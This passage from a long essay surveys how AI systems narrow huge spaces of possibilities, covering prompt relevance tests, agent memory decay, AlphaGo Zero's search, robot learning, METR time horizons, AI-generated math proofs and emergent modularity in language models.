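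*CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new material from the prompt and then apply it. All the models did worse as the material got longer. Longer material also contains more to learn, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length. But the test is closer to ordinary work, where the extra pages of a long document are rarely pure filler.

### Ten facts about a city

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tests models directly on the relevance problem. The prompt asks the model to act as a city guide for a visitor who wants to go to the library. It lists ten facts, including an old café on the street, children playing in a square, an apartment building that could collapse, train delays and mimosa in bloom. The model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, and then suggest a route. The model is then told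 that the path near the café has closed and that the visitor now wants to take a train to a museum afterwards.

Oka tested 13 models five times each and had ChatGPT-4o mark the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o itself 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The nine small open models averaged between 0 and 28.

The best part of the design is the change of plan, because it changes which facts matter. The café hardly matters until the path beside it closes, and the train delays matter only once the visitor wants a train. A model that decided only once which facts were relevant would fail. The high scores suggest that leading models of early 2025 could revise this judgement, but the scores deserve little trust, because the only marker was one of the tested models and no person checked its marks. The prompt also contains no map, so nobody can say which route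 is correct.

A perfect score would not show that a model had solved Dennett's problem. His robots had to find one important fact among everything they knew, without anyone suggesting that relevance was the issue. Oka's models were given only ten facts and explicitly told to sort them. Even Dennett's robot that labelled implications one by one could have sorted ten facts in time. A harder test would mention the unsafe building somewhere in a thousand pages, ask only for a route, and check whether the route avoided the building.

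### Who decides what enters the prompt?

In all these experiments, a person chose what the model read. Systems that work for hours produce and encounter far more text than fits in a prompt, so something has to keep choosing what the model reads.

Retrieval is one way to do this. Engineers typically cut documents into passages and convert each passage into a list of numbers. When the model writes a search query, a program converts that too, scores every passage by its similarity to the query, and puts the best few into the prompt, up to a limit the engineers set. This is much like attention with a cut-off, because a passage that just misses the cut has no influence. An agent studying ancient solar storms would find the report on tree rings only if it searched for tree rings, or if the program scored the two subjects as similar. A trained model may well know about that connection, but it is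 less likely to search for one that nobody has written about, so Fodor's problem arises again during retrieval, before attention begins.

Search tools can even make things worse. Lee and colleagues gave their models tools such as a document search and a calculator. The tools improved results on problems without distractions, but with any of the three kinds of distraction, the models did worse with tools than without them. Lee and colleagues suggest that models rely too heavily on tool results, carry early mistakes into later steps, and run further searches based on those mistakes.

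Agents also have to carry information forward from their own work. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) measured several abilities separately over long runs, including processing the current record and keeping a running count of records. The model had to rewrite the count at each step from its own previous output. Adding context disrupted the count far more than it disrupted processing the current record.

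Many agents keep notes or summaries, and the model itself usually selects what goes into them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on 19 ARC-style puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model went through the puzzles with the correct solutions available and updated its written lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6 per cent of them. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. The solutions were correct and the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the failures.

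They also let a coding agent manage its own memory over 400 steps, with several newer models:

| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Memory helped every model at first, but by the end only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with it. The other three did no better, or worse, than without it. Zhang and colleagues found that the models combined lessons from puzzles that had little in common and left out the conditions for applying them. Whoever writes a summary has to guess which details will matter to future tasks, which Fodor said nobody could know in advance.

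These failure rates come from particular experiments and don't measure how often poor selection causes agents to fail at ordinary work. GPT-5.6's gains in the ARC-AGI-3 games also suggest that summaries can help a great deal.

Keeping the original records often works better than rewriting them. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose between keeping, deleting and summarising past puzzles, the agents mostly kept them, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise after every round. An agent with its full records can decide which ones matter after it sees a new task. But the records grow as the agent works, and once they no longer fit in the prompt, the agent has to search them and may miss the one it needs.

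## Choosing among actions in Go, robotics and day-long tasks

An agent that has found the relevant facts still has to decide what to do. Tooby and Cosmides illustrated this difficulty with a person who can do any of 100 things each minute, and it arises in every task with many steps. The board game Go shows most clearly how a program can choose well while ignoring nearly all its options, because the rules are exact and every game has a winner.

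In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal positions at about 10^170 and the number of possible moves at about 250 a turn. If a game lasts 150 moves, there are about 250^150, or 10^360, ways to play it. Looking just six moves ahead involves 250^6, or about 240 trillion, sequences.

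### How AlphaGo Zero searches

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. It had first learned from 30 million positions in games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero followed a year later. Its network started with random weights and learned only from games the program played against itself.

For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability, which is a rough guess at how much attention the move deserves. It also estimates who will win. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the probabilities control the breadth of the search and the estimate controls its depth. If only five moves a turn deserve attention, looking six moves ahead involves 15,625 sequences instead of 240 trillion. Because the network can evaluate a position mid-game, the program doesn't have to play each sequence to the end. Earlier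 programs played to the end using random moves, and they had stalled below professional strength.

AlphaGo Zero has no fixed limit of five moves. Before each move in training, it makes 1,600 trips through the tree of possible continuations. At every step of a trip it takes the move with the highest score:

score = average result so far + c × probability × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

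An average result of 1 means that the move always led to a win, and −1 that it always led to a loss. The constant c sets how much the program explores. When a trip reaches a new position, the network judges it, and the program adds that judgement to the averages of all the moves that led there. Suppose c is 1 and the program has made 100 trips from the current position:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average result | Score |
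|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.30 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 0 (none yet) | 0.01 |

The next trip takes move B because the program has explored it much less than A, though its results have been slightly worse. Move C will get no visits in 1,600 trips unless both A and B start to look bad. After the last trip, the program usually plays the move it has visited most. In training it also adds random noise to the probabilities for the current position, so that it occasionally tries a move the network rated poorly.

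### How it learned which moves to ignore

The search is only as good as the network that guides it, and a network with random weights gives worthless advice. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes the training cycle, whose parts run at the same time on different machines. In simplified form:

1. The program plays a game against itself, searching before every move.
2. For each position, it records how often the search visited each move and who eventually won.
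3. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the visit counts and its estimate comes closer to the result.
4. The improved network guides the next games.

The visit counts are usually a better guide than the network's own probabilities, because the search has looked at what happens after each move. The network therefore learns to guess at once what the search needed 1,600 trips to find, and the next search starts from a better guess. Each game's final result provides a check on the network's judgments. Positions near the end of a game are probably the easiest to judge, and once the network judges them correctly, the search can use those judgments to evaluate earlier positions.

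After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the original AlphaGo, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). It had rediscovered many of the standard corner openings that human players study and found strategies outside traditional Go knowledge. AlphaGo Zero then beat the earlier program by 100 games to none, as *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) reports. In three days it had played nearly five million games. At 1,600 simulations a move, it had examined on the order of a trillion positions, a negligible share of the roughly 10^170 possible in Go.

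### What AlphaGo Zero started with

DeepMind gave the program the rules of Go, which specify the legal moves and how each one changes the board. The program therefore avoided the technical frame problem and could practise without a real board. DeepMind also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference, which turns each position into eight, and used a convolutional network, which suits a grid. The rules determine the winner, so the program had a definite measure of success, though whether any such measure could serve for life in general is a separate question.

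None of this is information about which moves are good. A successor, AlphaZero, did not use the symmetries and learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Reinforcement Learning* describes it as using no knowledge of the particular game except in the design of its network.

Even when two Go players choose moves at random, one of them wins, so the first games contain some information about which positions are better. A learner trying to learn the parity of ten secret bits gets no such information until it has the whole answer.

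*The Psychological Foundations of Culture* accepts that some general techniques are useful, including the ability to "recalibrate based on the consequences of actions", but holds that they are too weak without specialised ones. In Go, recalibration and a great deal of computation were enough. Tooby and Cosmides also thought that adding specialised methods to general ones should do no harm, but AlphaGo, which had the extra knowledge, lost every game to the self-taught AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so the comparison is not quite fair. But when DeepMind trained a copy of that network on human games alone, the copy was stronger only at first, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day.

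The search may not be essential to the learning. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, which also started without human data but did not search during training. After five months of training on seven graphics processors, it played at about AlphaGo's level.

Tooby and Cosmides can fairly object that an animal could not learn this way. They warn that a general-purpose mechanism has to learn by "trial and possibly fatal error". AlphaGo Zero, however, could lose millions of games without harm. This difference limits what we can infer about evolution from Go, but AlphaGo Zero is still a counterexample to the claim that a general system must evaluate every alternative.

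A program that ignores most moves can miss one that matters. Researchers trained a program to exploit a superhuman Go program, and human players have beaten superhuman programs by copying the strategy it found. The attacker leads the program to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and the program does not detect the danger until too late. Such positions are rare in self-play, so the network had few examples to learn from.

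### Picking up soda cans

Tooby and Cosmides wrote that a mind with as few built-in frames as some theories propose could not solve even simplified problems such as "identifying and picking up soda cans in the MIT artificial intelligence laboratory". They were criticizing those theories, not robots in general. A robot at MIT had already picked up soda cans, and the way it did so supports their argument.

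Jonathan Connell built the robot, called Herbert, in Rodney Brooks's group in the late 1980s. It drove around the laboratory's offices, found cans on desks and took them away. A laser scanner detected can-like shapes and steered the robot until it faced one. The arm began to reach whenever the wheels stopped turning, without any message from the scanner, and the two fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them. Herbert would therefore also take a can that somebody handed to it.

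At each stage Herbert's situation triggered the next action, so it never had to compare sequences of actions. But Connell had fitted Herbert's rules to cans, desks and its arm, so somebody would have had to write new ones for folding a shirt.

Later robots learned such skills from examples. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) started with a network already trained on pictures and text from the web. It then learned from about 130,000 demonstrations, which people had recorded by steering 13 robots over 17 months. The tasks included picking up drinks cans.

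RT-2 outputs each movement as a short string of numbers, much as a language model outputs words. Three numbers change the hand's position, three change its angle and one sets the gripper. Each can take 256 values, so there are 256^7, or about 7 × 10^16, possible commands at every step. The network chooses the numbers one at a time, each based partly on the earlier ones, so it scores 256 options seven times, or 1,792 in all.

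RT-2 succeeded 62 per cent of the time with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, compared with 32 per cent for RT-1, an earlier model that had learned from the same demonstrations without the web data. RT-2 was also far larger, so the web data may not explain the whole difference. The web data helped RT-2 recognise objects but did not teach it new movements, which it could learn only from the demonstrations.

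The company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model (2025) in homes that were not in its training data, where it tidied kitchens and bedrooms. The model first names a small task in words, such as picking up a plate, and then works out about a second of movement at a time. This divides one enormous choice into a choice of task and a choice of movement. The training data included about 400 hours of demonstrations by mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, although most of the examples came from other robots and the web. The model did better in new homes as the company added more homes to the training data. With about 100, it did roughly as well as a version trained in the test homes.

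Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics (2025) learned from thousands of hours of demonstrations. It could then learn a new short task from at most 100 more demonstrations, succeeding more than 70 per cent of the time on seven of the eight tasks in one test. Later that year, Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 model learned from its own attempts and people's corrections as well as from demonstrations. Adding the attempts and corrections more than doubled the rate at which it completed some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso.

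These robots have no rules for cans or plates, and much the same network design handles all their tasks. But none of them began with random moves, as AlphaGo Zero did. A robot arm that moves at random will practically never fold a shirt, so it would have no successes to learn from. It also can't practise as fast as AlphaGo Zero, which played five million games in three days. The people who steered the robots already knew how to grasp a plate, and their demonstrations excluded nearly all the useless movements before training began. This is relocation on a large scale, though training in 100 homes seems to be enough for the robots to apply what they learn in other homes.

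### Tasks that take a person more than a day

Computer work can involve much longer sequences of actions than tidying a kitchen. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Researchers time skilled people on many tasks, let the model attempt the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, which the model may finish much sooner.

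The 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on harder tasks with checkable answers.

If a model has 100 options each minute, there are 10^220 possible sequences of actions in 110 minutes and 10^3240 in 27 hours. A model that had to examine a fixed share of them would have needed 10^3020 times as much computation to advance from the shorter tasks to the longer ones. The 110-minute and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, but no correction for that could account for so large a factor. The number of possible sequences is evidently a very poor measure of how hard a long task is.

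The horizons are less exact than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated them to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The growth rate hardly changed, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. A tenfold increase in horizon also doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

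### What narrows the options

A language model acts by writing tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. A page of 1,000 tokens could be any of about 10^5000 strings, far more than the number of possible action sequences in 27 hours at 100 options a minute. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish. Pretraining on human text makes the gibberish extremely improbable and makes the model likely to do what a person might do next, such as reading an error message before changing a program. The model's token probabilities correspond to AlphaGo Zero's move probabilities, but they are learned from human writing instead of self-play.

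A model trained only by imitation is left with many plausible continuations, some of which fail. Reinforcement learning, which is practice with rewards for successful attempts, helps to distinguish these from the ones that succeed.

This works only if some attempts succeed. Suppose a task takes ten minutes and one of 100 options is right each minute. A model that chose at random would need about 100^10, or 10^20, attempts to succeed once. If imitation had already taught it to choose the right option half the time, it would need about 2^10, or 1,024. A model can learn Go without imitation because even random games have winners, but a random string of characters almost never passes a software test.

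The model can also check its work during the task, for example by running a program it has written. The benefit grows with the length of the task. Suppose a 27-hour task requires one decision a minute, or 1,620 decisions, and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. To succeed half the time, the model can make only about one mistake per 2,300 decisions. If tests catch nine out of ten mistakes in time to fix them, it can make about one per 230 and still succeed half the time.

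Real tasks are easier than this in one way, since many different programs may do the same job. The calculation still explains how a model can have a long horizon without choosing well every time. It needs to detect most of its bad choices, which is easier if the task gives feedback along the way, like the clicks of the burglar's lock.

### Four thousand mathematical problems

Finding a mathematical proof is a search whose answer can be checked very strictly. In October 2026 OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the resulting papers fell into 372 groups, one for each problem on which the model made progress. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of those 372 problems and settled special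 cases of another 27 per cent. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems it attempted.

The model did not reach these results by running through possible proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid service that gives its models longer to think. Leech and colleagues estimate this at between 1 and 20 million tokens. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent. If a proof had 100 steps, with 1,000 plausible options for each, there would be 10^300 candidates, and 20 million tokens would be enough to write out only a few thousand of them.

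Some mathematical questions suit trial and error. A single counterexample disproves a statement about all whole numbers, and a computer can test many numbers quickly. But only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples of this sort. Most were general proofs, in which a model has to find a line of argument.

OpenAI published complete proofs for 42 per cent of the problems, written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The check rejects an invalid step immediately, but it helps much less in choosing among valid steps, because a valid step can bring the proof no closer to completion. The model's ability to pick promising steps must therefore come from its training, which includes centuries of written mathematics.

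People also selected the problems and stated them precisely enough to specify what would count as a solution. The model made no progress on more than 90 per cent of them, so a precise goal and the ability to check each step were not enough to solve those problems with the computation OpenAI allowed.

### Where progress is hard to check

Models have improved fastest on tasks where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures sped up around when reasoning models arrived in 2024. It cautions that these measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because their answers are easy to check. Progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

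METR's latest tests included tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. No program can determine whether a proposed test is worth running, and a researcher may need months to find out.

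Results on ordinary work are also weaker than the long horizons suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at an 80 per cent success rate. Estimates based on METR's tests were 33 times as long as the horizon for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. The comparison is rough because Naam converted scores on a different index into METR's units, but even a much smaller gap would matter to anyone who wants to hand over a day's work.

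OpenAI's internal figures suggest that difficulty in checking is only part of the explanation. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Code is usually easier to test than a research idea, but a change to a large system can pass its own tests and still cause trouble elsewhere, just as the robot moved the bomb when it moved the wagon. The agent may therefore get no sign of the mistake while it is working.

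The widest choice is what to work on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that agents could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

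## What narrowed the possibilities in each case

Every learner that coped with too many possibilities had help from its architecture, its data, its computing power or the people who built it. Most had some of each, in very different proportions:

| Case | Architecture | Data | Computation | Choices by the builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, few secret bits | Ordinary networks of many designs | Random strings, with a faint signal about each secret bit | Grows steeply with each extra secret bit | Little beyond the training settings |
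| Parity, many secret bits | Little help, apart from specially constructed starting weights | Labels for the intermediate steps, or text that teaches algebra | Small, given the steps or the algebra | Steps that only someone who knew the secret could write |
| Image recognition | Filters or patches that keep neighbouring pixels together | Up to hundreds of millions of labelled photographs | Large | The categories, and altered copies of the pictures |
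| Grammar | A sequence model that favours nearby words | Ordinary text, in roughly the amount a child hears | Hundreds of passes through the text | Designs that had done well on language tests |
| ARC, small solvers | Symmetries of the grid, in some | The puzzles and altered copies of them | Seconds to days | Hand-written operations, or a list of harmless alterations |
| ARC, language models | A general transformer | Human text and code, then practice puzzles | Many proposed rules per puzzle | A program that checks rules against the examples |
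| Irrelevant facts | Attention, which compares everything in the prompt | Text in which only some facts matter | Grows with the square of the prompt's length | What goes into the prompt |
| Go | A network suited to grids | Games the program played against itself | Millions of games, with a search before each move | The rules and the definition of a win |
| Robots | A network pretrained on pictures and text | People's demonstrations | Practice limited by the speed of real arms | The tasks, and the movements people showed |
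| Day-long tasks and proofs | A general transformer | Human text and code, then practice | Large, in training and in use | Problems with checkable answers |

The architecture column contains almost nothing specific to a particular subject. Its most specific entries concern grids, and the assumption that neighbouring points are related suits both photographs and Go boards. Tooby and Cosmides predicted that any successful network would turn out to have structure suited to its subject, but before training these networks had almost no built-in structure for distinguishing faces from teapots or nouns from verbs.

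The columns can partly replace one another. Extra photographs made up for weaker assumptions about space, and repeated passes made up for a shortage of text. Computation is the least reliable substitute. Gradient descent can learn Go but fails to find the right subset of ten bits in a 100-bit string, even though Go has vastly more positions than the string has such subsets. This is because only Go rewards partial success.

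People also supplied a measure of success in every row, which supports Tooby and Cosmides's point that a learner needs a standard before it can improve. But the builders needed very different amounts of knowledge to make their choices. They could write down the rules of Go without knowing a good move, but they had to know the answer to a parity problem to label its steps. Go therefore comes close to escaping the problem, while labelling the parity steps only moves it from the learner to the builders. The robots are nearer to parity, because people had to show them the movements. Image recognition is nearer to Go, although people chose the categories.

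### Designs that survived a selection

The table may understate what the builders supplied, because it lists only identifiable choices. Chemla and Nefdt argue that laboratories selected today's designs for their scores on language tests, so those designs can contain helpful biases that nobody knowingly put there. The designs' success with language is therefore little evidence about learners without such biases.

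Benchmarks also become part of this process. A new benchmark is at first an independent check on existing models, but once researchers rank models by it and build on the winners, it works as a second training objective. Chemla and Nefdt compare the effect to publication bias in psychology, where failures go unpublished. Selection could also distort evidence about how models develop. Chemla and Nefdt cite a study in which language models, like children, learned verb agreement in plain statements before they learned it in questions. If engineers began to select models for learning in this order, the order would no longer be evidence of what the data alone can teach.

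Chemla and Nefdt propose a test that would avoid the problem. Researchers would agree on a way to sample learners at random from those with no specific bias for language, then show that the sampled learners acquire language as people do, from the same input. They know of no attempt to do this, and they accept that even defining "no specific bias for language" is hard.

Choosing what to sample from is just as hard. A computer program picked at random would almost never learn anything, so we could conclude nothing about language in particular from its failure with language. A fair sample would need learners that are good at something else. Researchers have run small versions of this experiment many times by testing a design on a subject that nobody selected it for.

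Engineers designed the transformer for translation. With few changes it also works on photographs and, in RT-2, on robot control, although they had not selected it for either. Biologists have trained much the same design on protein sequences, hiding some of the amino acids that make up each protein and having the network predict them. These networks pick up information about which parts of a protein touch when it folds. So whatever biases selection gave the transformer are useful far beyond language.

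This evidence has gaps. Engineers adapted the design to each new subject, and DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 combined attention with parts built for the geometry of proteins. RT-2 started from a network that had already learned from text and pictures, so it is not an independent case. Failed transfers probably get less publicity than successful ones, which is the kind of selection Chemla and Nefdt complain about.

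A more serious limitation is that nearly all this evidence comes from designs that engineers selected for language and that also work on images. It shows that those designs have broad biases, but not whether language needs biases of its own. A better test would be a design selected for something else and then tried on language. Convolutional networks come close, since engineers refined them mainly on images. Chemla and Nefdt mention that these networks have made a comeback in language tasks, which suggests that a design refined for vision can learn a good deal of language. But convolutional networks were among the designs that chose the word-order rule in the experiment with an ambiguous dataset. Designs that can all learn from text may still differ on the constructions that matter most to the argument for innate grammar.

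The size of a design also limits how much selection can have put into it. The code for an untrained transformer runs to a few hundred lines, and its starting weights are random. That is too little code to hold the vocabulary of English or a full description of its grammar, but it could hold a brief general preference, such as one for grouping things into larger units. Some linguists think universal grammar is about that brief.

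Selection has not made the models' biases human in general, either. Researchers have found nonsense strings that get correct answers from a model, such as the capital of a country, more reliably than plain English questions do. Children who learn English don't pick up a second code like this. Chemla and Nefdt are right that success with language alone is poor evidence about unbiased learners. The wider record suggests that selection favoured designs good at finding many kinds of structure, which is much less help than Tooby and Cosmides thought a learner needed.

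The training text also narrowed the possibilities, because its writers had already chosen what was worth mentioning. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Jacob Andreas that a text is evidence about whatever produced it, including its author's beliefs and intentions. The best way to continue the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 is to work out that the author was listing primes. In the same way, a network that predicts text well may come to represent what the writers knew and wanted. It can learn from a cookery book that salt matters and the colour of the spoon doesn't, without cooking anything. People found this out by cooking, so much of a language model's sense of relevance comes from what people had already learned, even if they weren't writing for a machine.

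### Could evolution have configured the modules?

Tooby and Cosmides think natural selection did for people what engineers did for networks. One can ask of evolution, too, whether it had to deal with the same excess of possibilities. Rich and colleagues turn evolution's task into a mathematical problem. It specifies a set of situations, how each one looks to the creature, the available actions, and a score between 0 and 1 for how good any actions are in each situation. It also specifies a class of minds that evolution could build. The task is to find a mind in that class for which

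average over all situations of score(actions the mind chooses, situation) ≥ minimum

The minimum only has to be above zero, so the mind can be far from optimal. In a massively modular mind, each module uses a small part of the available information, and several modules can act at once. The number of modules is also limited, so evolution cannot build one for every one or two situations.

Rich and colleagues proved that no method can solve this problem quickly in every case, on the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution. The proof is a reduction from a puzzle called exact cover by 3-sets, in which the solver has a set of items and a list of triples, and must choose triples that together contain every item exactly once. Suppose the items are A to F and the triples are ABC, ABD, CDE and DEF. The only solution is ABC and DEF. With 60 items and 100 triples, there are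 about 5 × 10^20 ways to choose the 20 triples needed. Even a selection that covers 57 items may be impossible to complete, so the solver may have to start again.

The puzzle can be turned into a simplified problem about modules. Let each item be a situation, and let each triple be a module that responds in three situations. Suppose the creature survives only if exactly one module responds in each situation, because with none it does nothing and with two the modules interfere with each other. A workable mind then exists only if the puzzle has a solution, so a quick method for configuring such minds would also solve the puzzles quickly. Rich and colleagues proved that exact cover can be quickly translated into their full problem for modular minds. They proved the same for two rival theories, one in which the mind uses a toolbox of simple rules of thumb and one in which it makes the best use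 of limited computing resources.

The result is different for a classically rational mind, which considers every combination of action and possible situation and takes the action with the highest expected value. Evolution would have little to configure, because one short program can do this in any environment. But running that program would take an astronomical amount of computation, whereas the minds that run quickly are hard to configure. The comparison slightly favors the classical mind because the scores are given as part of the problem, while real animals also had to evolve their wants.

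Rich and colleagues treat evolution as random mutation, reproduction and selection, and argue that random search is also subject to the limits on efficient computation. Evolution therefore doesn't escape those limits by being random and having no goal, and culture doesn't escape them either, for the same reason.

Guerzhoy's objection to worst-case proofs is harder to answer. The theorem explicitly covers every possible environment, so it does not confuse human data with arbitrary data as the Ingenia proof did. But our ancestors lived in one particular series of environments, and nobody has shown that these resembled difficult exact-cover puzzles. If one module helped a little by itself and a second helped a little more, selection could have added them one at a time. A lineage could also have avoided a problem it could not solve by living differently.

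Rich and colleagues partly accept this. They suggest that the world must be "friendly" to minds, and perhaps to evolution, in that it tends to present solvable problems. They doubt that evolution made the whole mind tractable in advance. They think evolution more likely did part of the work and left minds able to configure their own ways of choosing actions, which gives learning a large role.

The theorem therefore doesn't prove that modular minds could not evolve, but it does mean that Tooby and Cosmides can't judge general learners by the worst case while judging evolution by how it works in the actual world. If the world is regular enough for selection to find good modules in small steps, a learner may be able to use the same regularities. The case for built-in structure remains strong for dangers that an individual has little chance to learn about in one lifetime, such as toxins that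 harm an embryo, but it is much weaker for things an infant sees thousands of times a day.

### Specialised parts that form during training

Chemla and Nefdt also respond to the point that one design handles many tasks. They argue that a large network could contain two separate smaller ones and a mechanism that sends each input to the right one, so success at both tasks would not show that the network handles them in the same way. Recent research suggests they were partly right about trained networks, but also that training produces the separation.

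Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, examined six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, none of which had modules built in. They used 46 tasks from four areas that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about people. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and gave every unit a score:

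importance = difference in the unit's activity between the prompts × slope of the answer with respect to that activity

A unit scores highly if it reacts to the change and affects the answer. Han and colleagues compared the top 0.1 per cent of units for each task. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same area and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different areas. They then replaced the activity of a task's top units with those units' activity on the other prompt. This lowered accuracy by 25.9 per cent on other tasks in the same area, but by only 2.5 per cent on tasks in different areas. The pattern was least clear for reasoning about people, where the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 per cent.

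GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad division between language and everything else. This suggests that the other models' finer divisions come with the ability to reason and don't just reflect the words in the prompts, though GPT-2 is also far smaller.

It is more certain that some specialisation exists than where its boundaries lie. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, selected units by how strongly they responded to one kind of material. Disabling the units selected for mathematics often hurt reasoning about other minds more than disabling the units selected for reasoning about other minds. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compared 17 models and found some structure specific to individual languages in most of them, but which language stood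 out, and how clearly, depended on how importance was measured.

Whether a network uses separate units for different kinds of text seems to depend on how its data divide. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for units that were much more active for one kind of text than for others. In three models with up to 7 billion weights, about 1 per cent of units were this selective for English, Spanish, Chinese or computer code. Silencing the 2 per cent of units most selective for Chinese ruined one model's predictions of Chinese but had almost no effect on its predictions of English. None of 939,008 units passed the same threshold for school subjects such as biomedicine and the humanities, although a simple classifier could identify a question's subject from the network's activity.

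Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separate parts form only where the training data differ in their tokens, as Chinese and English do. That is probably too strong, since Han and colleagues found separate units for kinds of reasoning that were mostly expressed in English. Han and colleagues used larger models and measured what the answer depends on, which may reveal divisions that average activity doesn't show. Questions about biology and history may also require similar operations, whereas adding numbers and guessing someone's feelings do not. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest this too, because silencing the units for code lowered scores on arithmetic problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points.

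The builders of mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, do divide the network in advance. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The builders choose the number of experts, and training determines what each one does. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the units in six such models by how much they contributed to text in fields such as mathematics, medicine and code. The top 6.25 per cent of units overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent between two samples from the same field, compared with 15 to 24 per cent between samples from different fields. But these units were spread over experts that each served several fields, so the specialised parts that formed did not follow the builders' divisions.

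Dividing a network into modules does not guarantee that the modules will specialise. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, studied small networks wired as separate modules. The modules specialised only when the environment had features that could be separated, and mostly when the network's resources were tight.

Some traces of specialisation are present before training. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, found units in an untrained image network that responded selectively to faces. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, measured a small language model at every step of training, starting from its random initial weights. Before training, the top units for two closely related grammar tasks overlapped by 15 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent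 when one of the tasks had an extra adjective in the sentence. The 15 per cent overlap rose to more than half during training, mostly in two sudden jumps.

Li and Li call this a "pre-carved" map, but their evidence comes from two runs of one model and a single grammatical construction. A network with random weights can't do either task, so the early overlap probably arises only because similar prompts activate the same random units. Training may build on such chance overlaps, but they are very different from the structure Tooby and Cosmides had in mind, which natural selection had fitted to a problem.

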